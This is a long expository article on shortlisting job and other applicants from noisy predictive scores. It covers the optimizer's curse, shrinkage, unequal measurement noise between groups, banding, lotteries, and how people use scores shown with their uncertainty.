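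They showed a prototype to 30 recruiters, HR specialists and policymakers in a half-day focus group. The prototype listed candidates by average rank and put those with the most scattered ranks in a second table. Participants liked the general idea, but one warned that a separate table could make the model's uncertainty look like a fault in the candidate. Participants also said that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews. The study did not test whether recruiters choose better with such a display, a question covered in a later section.

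## Comparing candidates whose scores are unequally certain

Candidates A and B are tied only if 0.20 is the right average for both, and B's is probably lower. His score is based on only ten past cases. The firm is considering him because that score is high, and high scores based on little evidence tend to be too high.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example in which someone chooses among three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many attempts, but has a random error with a standard deviation (SD) of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chooser expects an average gain of 0.85 and gets nothing.

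The effect grows with the number of options. The résumé marks in the previous section had a typical error of six points. If 30 equally good applicants received such marks, the highest mark would be about 12 points too high on average. This happens even though no mark is biased, because the firm picks the applicant with the largest error in their favour.

Real differences between the options weaken the effect but don't remove it. When the true values are one SD apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

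The choice itself may be good. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who reached the same result independently, explains that the mistake is believing the estimate. A firm that forecasts its hires' total performance by adding up the scores of its top 50 will usually be disappointed, even if it chose the right 50. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, find the same fault in a popular way of evaluating new policies that relies on a model's predictions of what would have happened. Their case study is a system for matching refugees to places. "Winner's curse" is the older name and comes from auctions, where the winning bidder for a contract is often the one who most underestimated the cost.

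Selection is also worse when some scores are noisier than others. The noisiest scores have the largest errors, so candidates with those scores are overrepresented at the top of the ranking.

### Pulling estimates toward the average

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, known as shrinkage, that combines each estimate with what the chooser already knew about options of that kind. To apply it to B, the firm has to know how much hire rates really differ between trades.

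Suppose an employer has interviewed 50 people from each of many trades and hired 10% of them overall. If every trade had the same true hiring rate, chance alone would give the recorded rates a standard deviation (SD) of about 0.042. Their actual SD is 0.063. The variance of the recorded rates is the variance of the true rates plus the variance due to chance, so the true rates have an SD of about √(0.063² − 0.042²) = 0.047, and nearly all of them lie between 0.03 and 0.21.

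Knowing this is worth as much as a certain number of extra interviews, which the firm can calculate as 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.047² − 1, or about 40. It therefore adds 40 imaginary interviews with four hires to each candidate's record:

B: (2 + 4) / (10 + 40) = 0.12

A: (100 + 4) / (500 + 40) = 0.193

A and B are no longer tied, because interviewing A is worth about $1,390 on average and interviewing B only $300. B's 95% interval also narrows from 0.06–0.51 to 0.05–0.22, because a hire rate of one half would be unlike that of any trade the firm knows.

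The accuracy of the correction depends on the average it uses. The 10% comes from people whom recruiters chose to interview, and other applicants may do worse. The firm also chose to compare B with people from all trades. If his trade closely resembles one where the firm hires 25%, the firm should pull his estimate toward 0.25 instead, so it again faces the problem of choosing a reference class.

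For a score on a continuous scale, such as a test mark, the formula is

best estimate = *r* × score + (1 − *r*) × average,

*r* = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of the noise).

Here *r* is the reliability described in the previous section. If *r* is 1, the score is unchanged. If *r* is 0, the score carries no information and everyone gets the average.

When everyone has the same reliability and the same average, the formula lowers all the high scores but doesn't change the order. A calibration correction applied to the whole pool doesn't change the order either. Only a correction that accounts for how noisy each score is can change who gets an interview. A score that is already calibrated at every level of noise includes this correction, and shrinking it again would move it too close to the average.

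### Two groups, one measured better than the other

Suppose the firm's 1,000 applicants fall into two groups of 500. True quality has the same distribution in both, with an average of 0 and an SD of 1. Each score is the applicant's true quality plus a random error. The error has an SD of 0.5 in the first group and 1.0 in the second, perhaps because the firm designed its test around the first group's training. The firm wants the best 50 applicants, the top 5%.

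If it takes the 50 highest scores, the cut-off is 2.09. Scores in the first group have an SD of √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12, and 3.1% of them, or 15 people, clear the cut-off. Scores in the second have an SD of √(1 + 1) = 1.41, and 6.9%, or 35 people, clear it. The poorly measured group therefore gets 69% of the places, although it contains only half of the good applicants. The reliability is 0.8 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, so the true quality of the people chosen averages 2.02 and 1.36 respectively, and 1.56 overall. Their scores average 2.66, and the difference of 1.10 is the optimizer's curse.

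Now the firm shrinks each score toward the average, which is 0, by multiplying it by its reliability, and takes the 50 highest results. The cut-off for the shrunken scores is 1.32, which corresponds to a raw score of 1.65 in the first group and 2.65 in the second. The shares reverse, with the poorly measured group getting 15 of the 50 places, and the average true quality rises to 1.68. The shrunken scores of the people chosen also average 1.68, so the firm gets the quality it expected.

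After shrinkage, the remaining uncertainty in each estimate has an SD of 0.45 in the first group and 0.71 in the second. The firm might add that SD to each shrunken score as a bonus, perhaps to learn more about people its test measures badly. The poorly measured group then gets 47% of the places, and the average quality is 1.66.

| Rule | Score needed, first group | Score needed, second group | Second group's share of places | Average true quality |
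|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 2.09 | 2.09 | 69% | 1.56 |
| Highest shrunken scores | 1.65 | 2.65 | 31% | 1.68 |
| Shrunken score plus one SD | 1.81 | 2.37 | 47% | 1.66 |
| Shrunken score minus one SD | 1.55 | 3.00 | 17% | 1.66 |
| Same share of each group | 1.84 | 2.33 | 50% | 1.65 |

For a single round in which only average quality counts, no rule based on these scores can do better than shrinkage. But shrinkage largely shuts out the people whom the test measures badly. The bonus lets most of them back in and gives up about a sixth of what shrinkage gained. The loss is small because the bonus replaces people just above the cut-off with people just below it, who have nearly the same expected quality. Excessive caution lowers average quality by about as much: a firm that subtracts one SD also ends up at 1.66, and leaves the second group with 17% of the places.

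The result depends on shrinking the scores before adding noise. If the firm skips the shrinkage and adds one SD of noise to the raw scores, the second group gets 85% of the places and average quality drops to 1.43.

### How general the pattern is

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves that these reversals do not depend on the particular numbers used. It assumes a large pool, normally distributed quality and unbiased scores that are noisier for one group. If the groups have the same average quality and the firm selects fewer than half the applicants, ranking by raw score selects a larger share of the noisily scored group than of the other group, and ranking by shrunken score selects a smaller share. If the firm selects more than half, both results reverse. For example, a lender that approves 80% of applicants has a cutoff below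 the average score, so shrinkage helps people with noisy scores by raising low scores toward the average.

Their main theorem is that a quota taking the same share of each group gives a higher average quality than ranking by raw score, unless the firm selects exactly half the candidates, when the two rules coincide. A softer requirement does no worse than the raw ranking. One example is the American four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the other's. The proof shows that as the noisy group's share of the places increases, average quality rises to a single peak at the shrunken ranking and then falls. In the example, the peak is at 31% and the raw ranking gives the noisy group 69%, so any share in between improves on the raw ranking.

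A quota therefore helps a firm that ignores the noise, but not one that already shrinks its scores. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, proved a limit on how much the second firm can lose from a quota. For the two groups above, the limit is 9%, and the actual loss, from 1.68 to 1.65, is under 2%. They conclude that anyone considering a quota should first find out whether the decision-maker already shrinks its scores.

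The results weaken when the assumptions fail, though not by much in the cases tested. With a skewed distribution of quality, equal shares sometimes did worse than the raw ranking, by at most 0.1%, while the largest gain was about 40%. Another test took the 2009 grades of 384,977 students in an Indian university entrance exam as their true quality and added artificial noise, with more for women. Equal shares helped when the women's scores were much noisier than the men's. When the noise was similar and places were few, equal shares did about 2% worse than the raw ranking, because more men than women had very high grades.

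Hiring also has a second stage, and in the 2020 paper Emelianov and colleagues let the firm see each shortlisted person's true quality before making a final choice. Equal shares at the shortlist then improve the final result if the shortlist is only a little longer than the number of people needed, or if it includes more than half the applicants. For shortlists between those sizes, equal shares can make the result worse, by up to 2% in the simulations. In one simulation, where the firm chose 10% of applicants, the harm began when the shortlist exceeded about 20%. So a firm that interviews ten people for every hire can't assume that equal shares will help.

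The interview favours less predictable candidates because the firm can drop those who turn out badly. Suppose two applicants in the example both have a shrunken score of 1.32, and the firm hires only people whose true quality proves to be above 2. The chance of being hired is 7% for the applicant from the well-measured group and 17% for the other. A score that predicts hires accounts for this difference, provided the firm has shrunk it as it did for B.

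### Statistical discrimination

Economists reached the same formula while trying to explain differences in pay. In a 1972 article, Edmund Phelps imagined an employer who sees a fallible test result and a worker's race or sex, and sets pay equal to the worker's expected productivity given both. Later writers called this statistical discrimination, because the employer acts on group averages and does not dislike the group.

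Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, argued that Phelps's model doesn't explain much. Phelps had assumed that the test predicted ability better for Black workers. Aigner and Cain thought the opposite more plausible, since the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less well for Black students. But whichever group the test is less accurate for, it doesn't lower that group's average pay if the groups have equal average ability and everyone finds work. The group's strongest members earn less than they would with a better test and its weakest members earn more, and the two effects cancel.

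They described two ways in which the cancelling can fail. Employers may dislike uncertainty and pay less to anyone whose ability is harder to predict. Or workers in the bottom half of the distribution may never be hired. In an extreme case, a test measures white workers' ability perfectly and gives no information about Black workers' ability, and employers hire only people whose expected ability is above average. They hire half the white workers and no Black workers, although ability is the same in both groups. The firm with 50 places for 1,000 applicants faces a milder version of this problem. It hires only from the top, so the gains at the bottom go to people it rejects.

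Aigner and Cain doubted that dislike of uncertainty could explain wage gaps of perhaps 10% to 30%, because large firms can spread the risk over many workers and less cautious employers would bid up the wages of people others undervalued. They thought the case in which only the top candidates are selected applied better to college admissions than to the labour market. Their doubts concern wages, which can adjust, but interview places are not sold, so a rejected applicant cannot compete for one on price.

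### When the averages differ

If group averages also differ, the formula pulls two people with the same score toward different averages. Suppose one group averages 0 and another −0.5, and an applicant in each has a true quality of 2. With a reliability of 0.8, their shrunken scores average 1.6 and 1.5. With a reliability of 0.5, they average 1.0 and 0.75. The penalty for belonging to the lower group is (1 − *r*) times the gap between the group averages, so it disappears when the test is perfect and grows as reliability falls.

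Aigner and Cain don't count this as economic discrimination, because each group's pay still matches its productivity. They trace the gap to unequal schooling and other discrimination that people face before they look for work. Yet they call the unequal treatment of equally able people "profoundly disturbing", and take some comfort that it should shrink as employers learn more. This is less reassuring in hiring, because an employer learns nothing about the people it turns away.

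Unequal noise can outweigh a real difference in averages. By the general theorems in the 2021 paper, the poorly measured group in the example would have to be 0.31 SD better on average than the other group to get an equal share of the 50 places under shrinkage. Under the raw ranking, it could be 0.49 SD worse and still get an equal share. If one group does badly in a firm's selections, the firm can't tell from that alone whether the group is weaker or the test measures it less accurately.

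A gap between two groups' average scores also matters more as the cut-off rises. Kreiter (2013), in *A measurement perspective on affirmative action in U.S. medical education*, cites a calculation showing that if the averages are one SD apart, a cut-off that admits 10% of the higher-scoring group admits only 1% of the other.

### Should anyone lose a place for being hard to measure?

In the example, applicants with a true quality of 2 are in the top 2% or 3%. Under shrinkage, such an applicant has a 75% chance of a place if they are from the well-measured group and a 26% chance if they are from the other. The less well-measured applicant did nothing to cause this gap. The firm chose the test, and if the noise comes from a lack of past cases, the firm's own earlier choices probably caused that lack.

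This is a strong objection, but it doesn't support going back to raw scores. The raw ranking gives the same two applicants similar chances, 43% and 46%, but it does so by giving many of the other places to people in the second group who were merely lucky, and who displace strong applicants in the first group. A bad test hurts someone under every rule. Shrinkage mostly hurts the good applicants whom the test can't identify, while raw scores hurt the firm and the well-measured applicants.

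*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) proposes a ranking that deliberately shares the burden of uncertainty. It aims to select the same proportion of qualified candidates from each group, as a lottery among all of them would, while still using the predictions. It guarantees that the burden on each group is roughly equal and limits the extra loss to the employer. The bonus in the example has a similar but cruder effect, giving the two strong applicants chances of 65% and 36%. Both methods use group membership openly, which raises legal questions that a later section covers.

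Shrinkage may also lead applicants to prepare less. If the firm counts only half of each point on a test, an applicant gains half as much from preparing for it. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) extends the model to candidates who choose how much effort to put in, and attributes the unequal noise to interviewers who know some groups better than others.

The best reply to the objection is to measure the second group more accurately. Suppose everyone in that group takes another test, just as noisy as their first but with unrelated errors, and the firm averages the two results. Under shrinkage, the group's share of the places rises from 31% to 42%, and the average quality of the people chosen rises from 1.68 to 1.77. Averaging four tests per person would reduce the noise to the first group's level. Each group would then get half the places and the average quality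 would reach 1.84, so the firm would gain more from the extra tests than it gained from shrinkage. It could save money by retesting only people near the cut-off.

Kreiter reports that traditional medical school admission interviews predict performance poorly, at least partly because they are unreliable, and that some schools have replaced them with a series of short, structured interviews. These multiple mini-interviews give reasonably reliable results, which are moderately correlated with later performance. Aigner and Cain expected employers to develop tests suited to each group, as others had already done by translating tests for foreign workers. Errors have to be unrelated to cancel out across several tests, and someone who takes four tests in a language they read badly will probably score lower than they should on all four.

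Better measurement has limits. Emelianov and colleagues consider unequal noise "mostly inevitable and hardly fixable". A firm can reduce B's measurement error by giving him a work test, but it won't know how to interpret the result if it has no record of how people from his trade do at interview. It can only build that record by interviewing people like B, and it has to decide how many of its 50 places to give them.

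## Drawing up the shortlist

After shrinkage, candidate A's score is 0.193 and candidate B's is 0.12. Whether either gets an interview depends on where the firm ends its list. The firm can fill a fixed number of places, interview everyone above a fixed score, or keep adding people until it expects the list to contain enough hires.

### Places, a bar or a target

A fixed number of places suits a firm whose interviewers have limited time, and it only requires the scores to rank candidates correctly. But the score needed to get in depends on who else applies, so B might make the shortlist when there are few good applicants and miss it when there are many.

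A fixed bar, such as the break-even probability of 0.10, treats an applicant the same whoever else applies, and the firm can answer people as they apply. A and B both clear this bar. But the firm can't predict how many interviews it will hold, and the method depends on accurate scores near the bar. The break-even rule with 50 places combines a bar at 0.10 with a cap of 50 people.

A target suits a firm with a set number of vacancies. If it needs five hires, it goes down the ranking and adds up the calibrated scores until they reach five. It stops after 13 people if the best applicants all score 0.40, and after 42 if they all score 0.12. Five is only the average result, so 13 people at 0.40 produce fewer than five hires about 35% of the time, and the firm would need 18 to have a 90% chance of at least five. A target also doesn't limit the cost per hire. If the best applicants score 0.08, each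 hire costs $18,750 in interviews and brings in $15,000.

### Making the list long enough

Adding up scores predicts the number of hires only if the scores are accurate for the current applicants, and calibration doesn't ensure that. Among past candidates who scored 0.20, the firm hired 24% of those from its own industry and 8% of the career changers. To get ten hires, it would list 50 people at 0.20. It would expect 12 hires if all 50 came from the industry, but only four if all were career changers. The scores would be identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the scores could adjust the length of the list to account for the difference.

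Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection*, prove this with an extreme case in which some applicants are certain to be qualified, others have a 5% chance, and a calibrated score gives them all the same number. Suppose a chooser wants five qualified people from 100 applicants. If all 100 are certain to be qualified, a list of five is enough, but if each has a 5% chance, the list must include everyone. A rule that can't tell these pools apart lists the same number from both, so it misses the right length by at least 47 people in one of them.

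They therefore settle for a guarantee about the average pool. Their method, calibrated subset selection, works with any score:

1. Collect *n* past candidates with known outcomes who resemble the new applicants and whom the model did not train on.
2. For each possible cut-off, find the share of all *n* who scored at or above it and also turned out to be qualified.
3. Divide the number of qualified people wanted by the number of applicants, and add a safety margin of √(ln(2/α) / 2*n*), where α is the accepted risk of falling short.
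4. Use the highest cut-off at which the share from step 2 reaches the figure from step 3.

The margin covers the error at every cut-off at once, so the firm can search all of them without invalidating the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − α, the resulting lists contain the wanted number of qualified people on average.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on American census records, counting employed people as qualified. They drew pools of 100 people, about 20 of them qualified, and aimed to shortlist five qualified people with α at 0.10. Lists based on the raw scores, or on scores corrected by Platt scaling or isotonic regression, fell short too often. This comparison is harsh on the alternatives, because a method that aims at exactly five with no margin should fall slightly short about half the time. Stronger evidence is that when the researchers replaced more of the scores with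 random numbers, or used fewer past cases, their method's lists grew longer but still contained enough qualified people.

The margin adds 1.2 people to the target of five in a test like this, with 10,000 past cases and pools of 100, but it adds 39 for the firm, which has 1,000 past cases and 1,000 applicants. Even if the calibration table described a random sample of applicants, the firm would have to list about 170 people to be 90% sure of averaging five hires, although 13 people at 0.40 should be enough. The firm would need about 1.5 million past cases to cut the margin to one person. Its actual record also comes from people whom recruiters picked, so it doesn't meet the condition in step 1. The method is better suited to large lenders or hiring platforms.

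A variant sets a separate target and cut-off for each group of applicants. If one group has a sixteenth as many past cases as another, its margin is four times as large, and so its list is longer. This shifts the burden of uncertainty from the candidates to the employer, who then has a reason to collect more data about the group. Shrinkage shifts the burden to the candidates, and in the previous section it cut the poorly measured group to 31% of the places.

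### Strong candidates ranked below weaker ones from their own group

Even a calibrated score can put people in the wrong order within a group. The table adds 200 applicants who scored 0.10 to the 200 who scored 0.20.

| | Hired at a score of 0.20 | Hired at a score of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| From the industry | 36 of 150 (24%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Career changers | 4 of 50 (8%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Everyone | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

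The score is calibrated at both levels, but a firm with a cut-off of 0.15 interviews the career changers with an 8% chance and rejects those with a 12% chance. The interview results then make career changers as a group look worse than they are.

Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, propose a condition that rules this out. Within every group, a higher score must never go with a lower success rate. This is weaker than calibration within groups, because the success rates don't have to match the scores. Their algorithm merges neighbouring score levels until every group meets the condition, while keeping as many levels as possible.

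This repair would give all 400 people in the table a score of 0.15. A firm with 200 places would then choose at random and make 30 hires on average instead of 40. With career changers, the firm would do better to let the model use the fact that someone is changing careers. The repair is more useful for traits such as race or citizenship, which the law may forbid a model to use.

Okati and colleagues also tested their method on census data. With 15 score levels, more than 30% of non-citizens scored below other non-citizens who were less likely to be employed, but this happened to almost nobody born in the United States. These reversals affected under 5% of all people when there were ten score levels or fewer, and over 12% when there were 40. Some are probably sampling noise, because each rate is estimated from few people when groups are small and score levels are fine. After the repair, lists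 meant to contain five qualified people were only slightly longer.

### Limiting the share of failures

A chooser may worry more about filling the list with bad people than about missing good ones. Conformal prediction may not prevent this, because its guarantee is an average over everyone, including people the chooser would never pick. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) gives an example from a search for HIV drugs in which about 3% of the compounds were active. Among the compounds whose 90% prediction set contained only "active", about 80% were inactive. With 99% prediction sets, the share was still over 35%.

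Their alternative, conformal selection, limits the expected share of failures among the people chosen. Suppose the firm has five candidates for a final round and wants a failure rate of at most 20% among those it takes. Its record of this stage covers 19 people. It rejected nine of them, whose scores were 0.70, 0.50, 0.45, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10.

For each new candidate, the firm counts the past failures with a higher score, adds one, and divides by 20, which is the number of past cases plus one. This p-value estimates how often a candidate both scores this high and fails. Multiplying it by five gives the expected number of such failures among the five candidates, and dividing that number by the length of the shortlist gives their expected share of the list.

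| Candidate's score | Past failures with a higher score | p-value | Share of failures if the list ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 | 5 × 0.05 / 1 = 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 | 5 × 0.05 / 2 = 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.10 | 5 × 0.10 / 3 = 0.17 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 0.20 | 5 × 0.20 / 4 = 0.25 |
| 0.22 | 6 | 0.35 | 5 × 0.35 / 5 = 0.35 |

The firm takes the longest list whose share is no more than 0.20, which is the top three. This step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which statisticians use to limit false findings when they run many tests. With a limit of 0.10 the firm would take nobody, even though two candidates outscored every past failure, because 19 cases are too few to support a limit that strict.

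Jin and Candès tried the method on a public dataset of 215 job applicants, counting a job offer as success. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average share of failures on the shortlist stayed within the chosen limit, whether that was 10%, 20% or 50%. At 20% and 50%, the method found almost all the successful applicants, though success was fairly easy to predict in this dataset.

The guarantee covers only the average over many rounds, and an empty list counts as having no failures. A firm whose lists were empty half the time could average 40% failures on the others and still meet a 20% limit. The guarantee also requires new applicants to resemble past ones, and Jin and Candès warn that the candidates on record from last year may have been better than average.

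It is hard to set a sensible limit for the firm's first-round interviews. Assume that 1,000 new applicants match the people in the calibration table. Even the 50 strongest fail 60% of the time, so a limit of 50% would usually give an empty list. A limit of 70% would give about 90 people. A limit of 90%, which looks like the break-even figure, would include almost everyone, because the strong candidates' successes would offset the failures of people with hardly any chance. The firm would earn nothing, whereas interviewing only the 250 people above 0.15 would earn it $525,000. A limit on the average failure rate doesn't show whether the last person added was worth an interview. It makes more sense for a recruitment agency that has promised its clients a certain success rate.

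### Score bands

Whatever rule ends the list, the people on either side of the cut are nearly alike. Personnel psychologists have a long-standing way to treat such people as tied, which Cascio, Outtz, Zedeck and Goldstein proposed in 1991. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (1998), in *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection*, give the formula:

band width = *C* × SD × √(1 − reliability) × √2,

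where *C* is 1.96 for 95% confidence and the rest is the typical error in the difference between two people's scores. For a test with an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, that error is 4.47 points, and 1.96 times that is 8.8. The employer starts at the highest score, treats everyone within 8.8 points of it as equally qualified, and chooses among them on other grounds.

The band's width depends heavily on the reliability of the scores. Below a reliability of about 0.87, the band is wider than a full SD, and *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* warns that such bands can include much of the applicant pool. In *Creating Test Score Bands for Assessments Involving Ratings*, Scherbaum, Dickson and colleagues (2018) examined structured interviews for 37 municipal jobs and found reliabilities from 0.26 to 0.93. At a reliability of 0.45, someone 2.5 SDs above the average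 would tie with a third of all applicants. Scherbaum and colleagues recommend bands of one standard error of the difference instead of two, which keeps the bands usable but lowers the confidence level from 95% to 68%.

*Corrections to Twenty Years of Banding* (2010) argues that the usual banding formula is wrong and that researchers often forget that extreme scores tend to fall back toward the average. Adjusting for this with shrinkage widens the 8.8-point band to 9.2 points, but at a reliability of 0.45 it widens the band from 2.1 SDs to 3.1.

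A more basic problem is that two people may have different true scores even when a test can't separate them with 95% confidence. If one applicant scores five points above another on the test with a reliability of 0.9, the higher scorer also has the higher true score about 86% of the time. With one place to fill and no other information, the firm should take the higher scorer.

Aguinis and colleagues object that the band is based only on test scores, when employers care about job performance. Test scores typically correlate at 0.2 to 0.5 with job performance, so people with equal scores may perform very differently. Aguinis and colleagues therefore build the band on performance ratings and then convert it back into test scores. With a correlation of 0.30 and a reliability of 0.60 for the ratings, their band is three SDs wide, and on their five-point test it would cover over four-fifths of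 applicants. Much of that width comes from noise in supervisors' ratings, and this noise doesn't affect which applicant is likely to do better.

### Choosing among near-equals

The loss from ignoring small differences depends on how many people the firm treats as tied. The table assumes 1,000 applicants, 50 places, and normally distributed scores with an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.9.

| Rule | Certain of a place | In the draw | Average true quality, in points above the pool |
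|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 50 scores | 50 | 0 | 18.6 |
| Top 25, then draw 25 from the next 50 | 25 | 50 | 18.0 |
| Draw among people whose own 95% interval contains the 50th score | 12 | 141 | 15.5 |
| Draw among people within 8.8 points of the 50th score | 6 | 215 | 13.3 |

A narrow draw lowers quality by 3%, and the widest lowers it by 28%. The loss grows faster than the number of people in the draw because each wider draw adds weaker candidates.

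Choosing within a band by a second criterion unrelated to quality, such as who applied first, loses as much expected quality as a random draw. Supporters of bands mostly wanted to use diversity as the second criterion, and a later section covers how far the law allows that. If the criterion predicts quality, as a work test would, the firm should add it to everyone's score. Using it only inside the band misses people just outside, some of whom would have done very well on the test.

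The main argument for a lottery is fairness. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, draw on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that giving something scarce to the person with the strongest claim completely overrides everyone else's claims, even those almost as strong. Broome would give everyone a chance in proportion to their claim. The philosopher Brad Hooker replied that this would be very unfair when the claims are far apart, since someone with a weak claim could win. Jain and colleagues accept this point for very strong and very weak claims, and would limit the lottery to people near the cut-off. In hiring, an applicant's claim depends largely on merit, which the score estimates, so the argument is strongest where the score can't rank people reliably.

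They also worry that the same people will be rejected everywhere. Over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier, HireVue, for automated hiring tools. If ten employers ranked the same 1,000 applicants identically and each took the top 50, 950 people would get nothing. If each employer held its own draw for 25 of its places, as in the second row of the table, about 925 would still get nothing. The reduction was larger in simulations by Jain and colleagues, where employers selected a quarter of the applicants. With more than two employers, giving up 2% of the expected value cut the share rejected everywhere by more than 20%.

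Research funders already hold such lotteries. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) traces them to New Zealand's Health Research Council in 2013. Most funders draw at random among all proposals above a quality threshold, so a clearly stronger proposal can lose to one that barely passed. The Swiss National Science Foundation instead draws only among proposals whose intervals contain the funding line, which is the method in the third row of the table.

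Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder with a full probability model of quality can always do at least as well with a fixed choice as with a lottery. Their argument for randomising applies when the funder trusts only the intervals. If two proposals have overlapping intervals and there is money for only one, a fixed choice could be wrong every time, while a coin toss picks the better proposal half the time, whichever it is. This argument suits grant panels, which rarely learn whether they chose well. A firm with interview records can estimate probabilities, so it has less reason to guard against the worst case by randomising.

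### The edge of a band

The psychologist Frank Schmidt argued in 1991 that all banding is "fatally flawed logically", because it ignores large differences inside the band and acts on tiny ones at its edge. With a band of 8.8 points, someone 8.7 points below the top scorer can be chosen, but someone 8.9 points below can't. *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* (1995) acknowledges this inconsistency but finds it in many other measurement and decision systems that people use without complaint.

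A plain ranking also has a cutoff, between the 50th and 51st applicants, but it never places a lower score above a higher one. Banding can, so the reply doesn't fully answer Schmidt. A lottery with equal chances has the same weakness. In the second row of the table, the 75th applicant has a 50% chance and the 76th has none.

The firm can avoid a sharp cut-off by letting the chances of selection fall gradually. Jain and colleagues tested a way to do this on Swiss unemployment records, choosing the quarter of people most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 put in the top quarter got a place, and the others entered a draw weighted by the number of versions that chose them. With random forests, 32% of the places went to the draw. The share of chosen people who stayed unemployed that long fell from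 64.3% without a draw to 64.1%, compared with 63.7% when the same number of places went to a draw near the cut-off. With decision trees, whose versions differed much more in whom they chose, 74% of the places went to the draw and the share fell from 62.9% to 61.5%.

The firm could do the same with the refits it already uses to measure uncertainty. An applicant who reaches the top 50 in 30 of 100 refits would get half the weight of one who does so in 60. The firm can decide how many applicants to include in the draw based on what the draw costs. If their probabilities are all within 0.02 of each other, each place filled by the draw costs at most $300 on average.

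## How people use scores shown with their uncertainty

A shortlisting rule determines who is shortlisted only if the firm follows it. In many firms a recruiter looks at the scores and then decides, and loan officers and tax inspectors may do the same. Their employer can show them the score alone, such as 0.20, or add an interval or some other indication of how uncertain it is. This helps only if it gives them information they can use and they use it well.

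### What an ideal recruiter could gain

Hullman and colleagues ask how well a perfectly rational person could decide using a given display of uncertainty. A recruiter shown a calibrated probability only has to apply the break-even rule.

A conformal prediction set offers no such rule. The guarantee is about how often the set contains the actual outcome, so a recruiter who sees "either" still has to work out how likely each outcome is. Hullman and colleagues call the optimal use of a set "underdefined" and describe several strategies people might adopt.

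Suppose a recruiter interviews everyone whose set includes "hired". The table shows this strategy applied to the 1,000 people in the earlier calibration table, with no limit on places.

| Guarantee | Interviews | Hires | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 450 | 76 | $465,000 |
| 95% | 250 | 60 | $525,000 |
| 90% | 50 | 20 | $225,000 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The best guarantee depends on what an interview costs and what a hire is worth, but the sets are calculated without either figure. If interviews cost $750, the 97% sets would beat the 95% sets by $90,000.

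A set also contains less information than the score it is based on. With 50 places and 95% sets, the recruiter would have 250 people marked "either". Choosing 50 of them at random would produce 12 hires on average, compared with 20 from choosing the 50 highest scores.

Intervals, by contrast, add information that the score leaves out. For a single interview, the interval's width doesn't matter to a recruiter who knows only the score, but it does to one who has her own evidence. Suppose she remembers that her last employer hired four of ten people like candidate A and four of ten like candidate B. After shrinkage, A's score is 0.193 and B's is 0.12. Adding her ten cases to each record raises A's score only to 0.196 but B's to 0.167, which raises the value of interviewing B from $300 to $1,000. From the scores alone, she couldn't know how much weight to give her own evidence for each candidate.

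### Experiments with prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. A third of the participants got no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set, which was shorter when the model was more confident. The researchers matched the lists and sets so that both contained the right answer about equally often.

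Participants with sets were more accurate than those without help by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations of individual accuracy, and more accurate than those with lists by 0.4 to 0.7. On the Reddit comments, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with lists, but the model alone was 67.2% accurate. On the names, the model was also more accurate than the people it helped. People were more accurate than the model only on the photographs, where they were more accurate even without help.

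Sets helped most when they contained a single answer, so part of the gain probably came from people accepting a confident model's choice. When the researchers increased the average size of the sets for the comments from 2.49 answers to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

Simpler displays can do nearly as well as conformal sets. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) describes a trial in which 599 people labelled images using 1,000 categories. They were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the model's top guess and its confidence, 64% with its top ten guesses, and 66% with a conformal set. On easy images that the researchers had distorted, people were right 79.5% of the time with sets and 89.6% with the single guess. On the hardest distorted images, where the sets averaged about 90 labels, people with sets did no better than people with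 no help (51% and 52%).

Other researchers have required people to choose from the prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports an experiment in which 2,751 people sorted images into 16 categories. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the model was right 84.8%. People who had to choose from the set did better than people who could also answer "other", presumably because those with that option rejected sets containing the right answer more often than they rejected sets without it.

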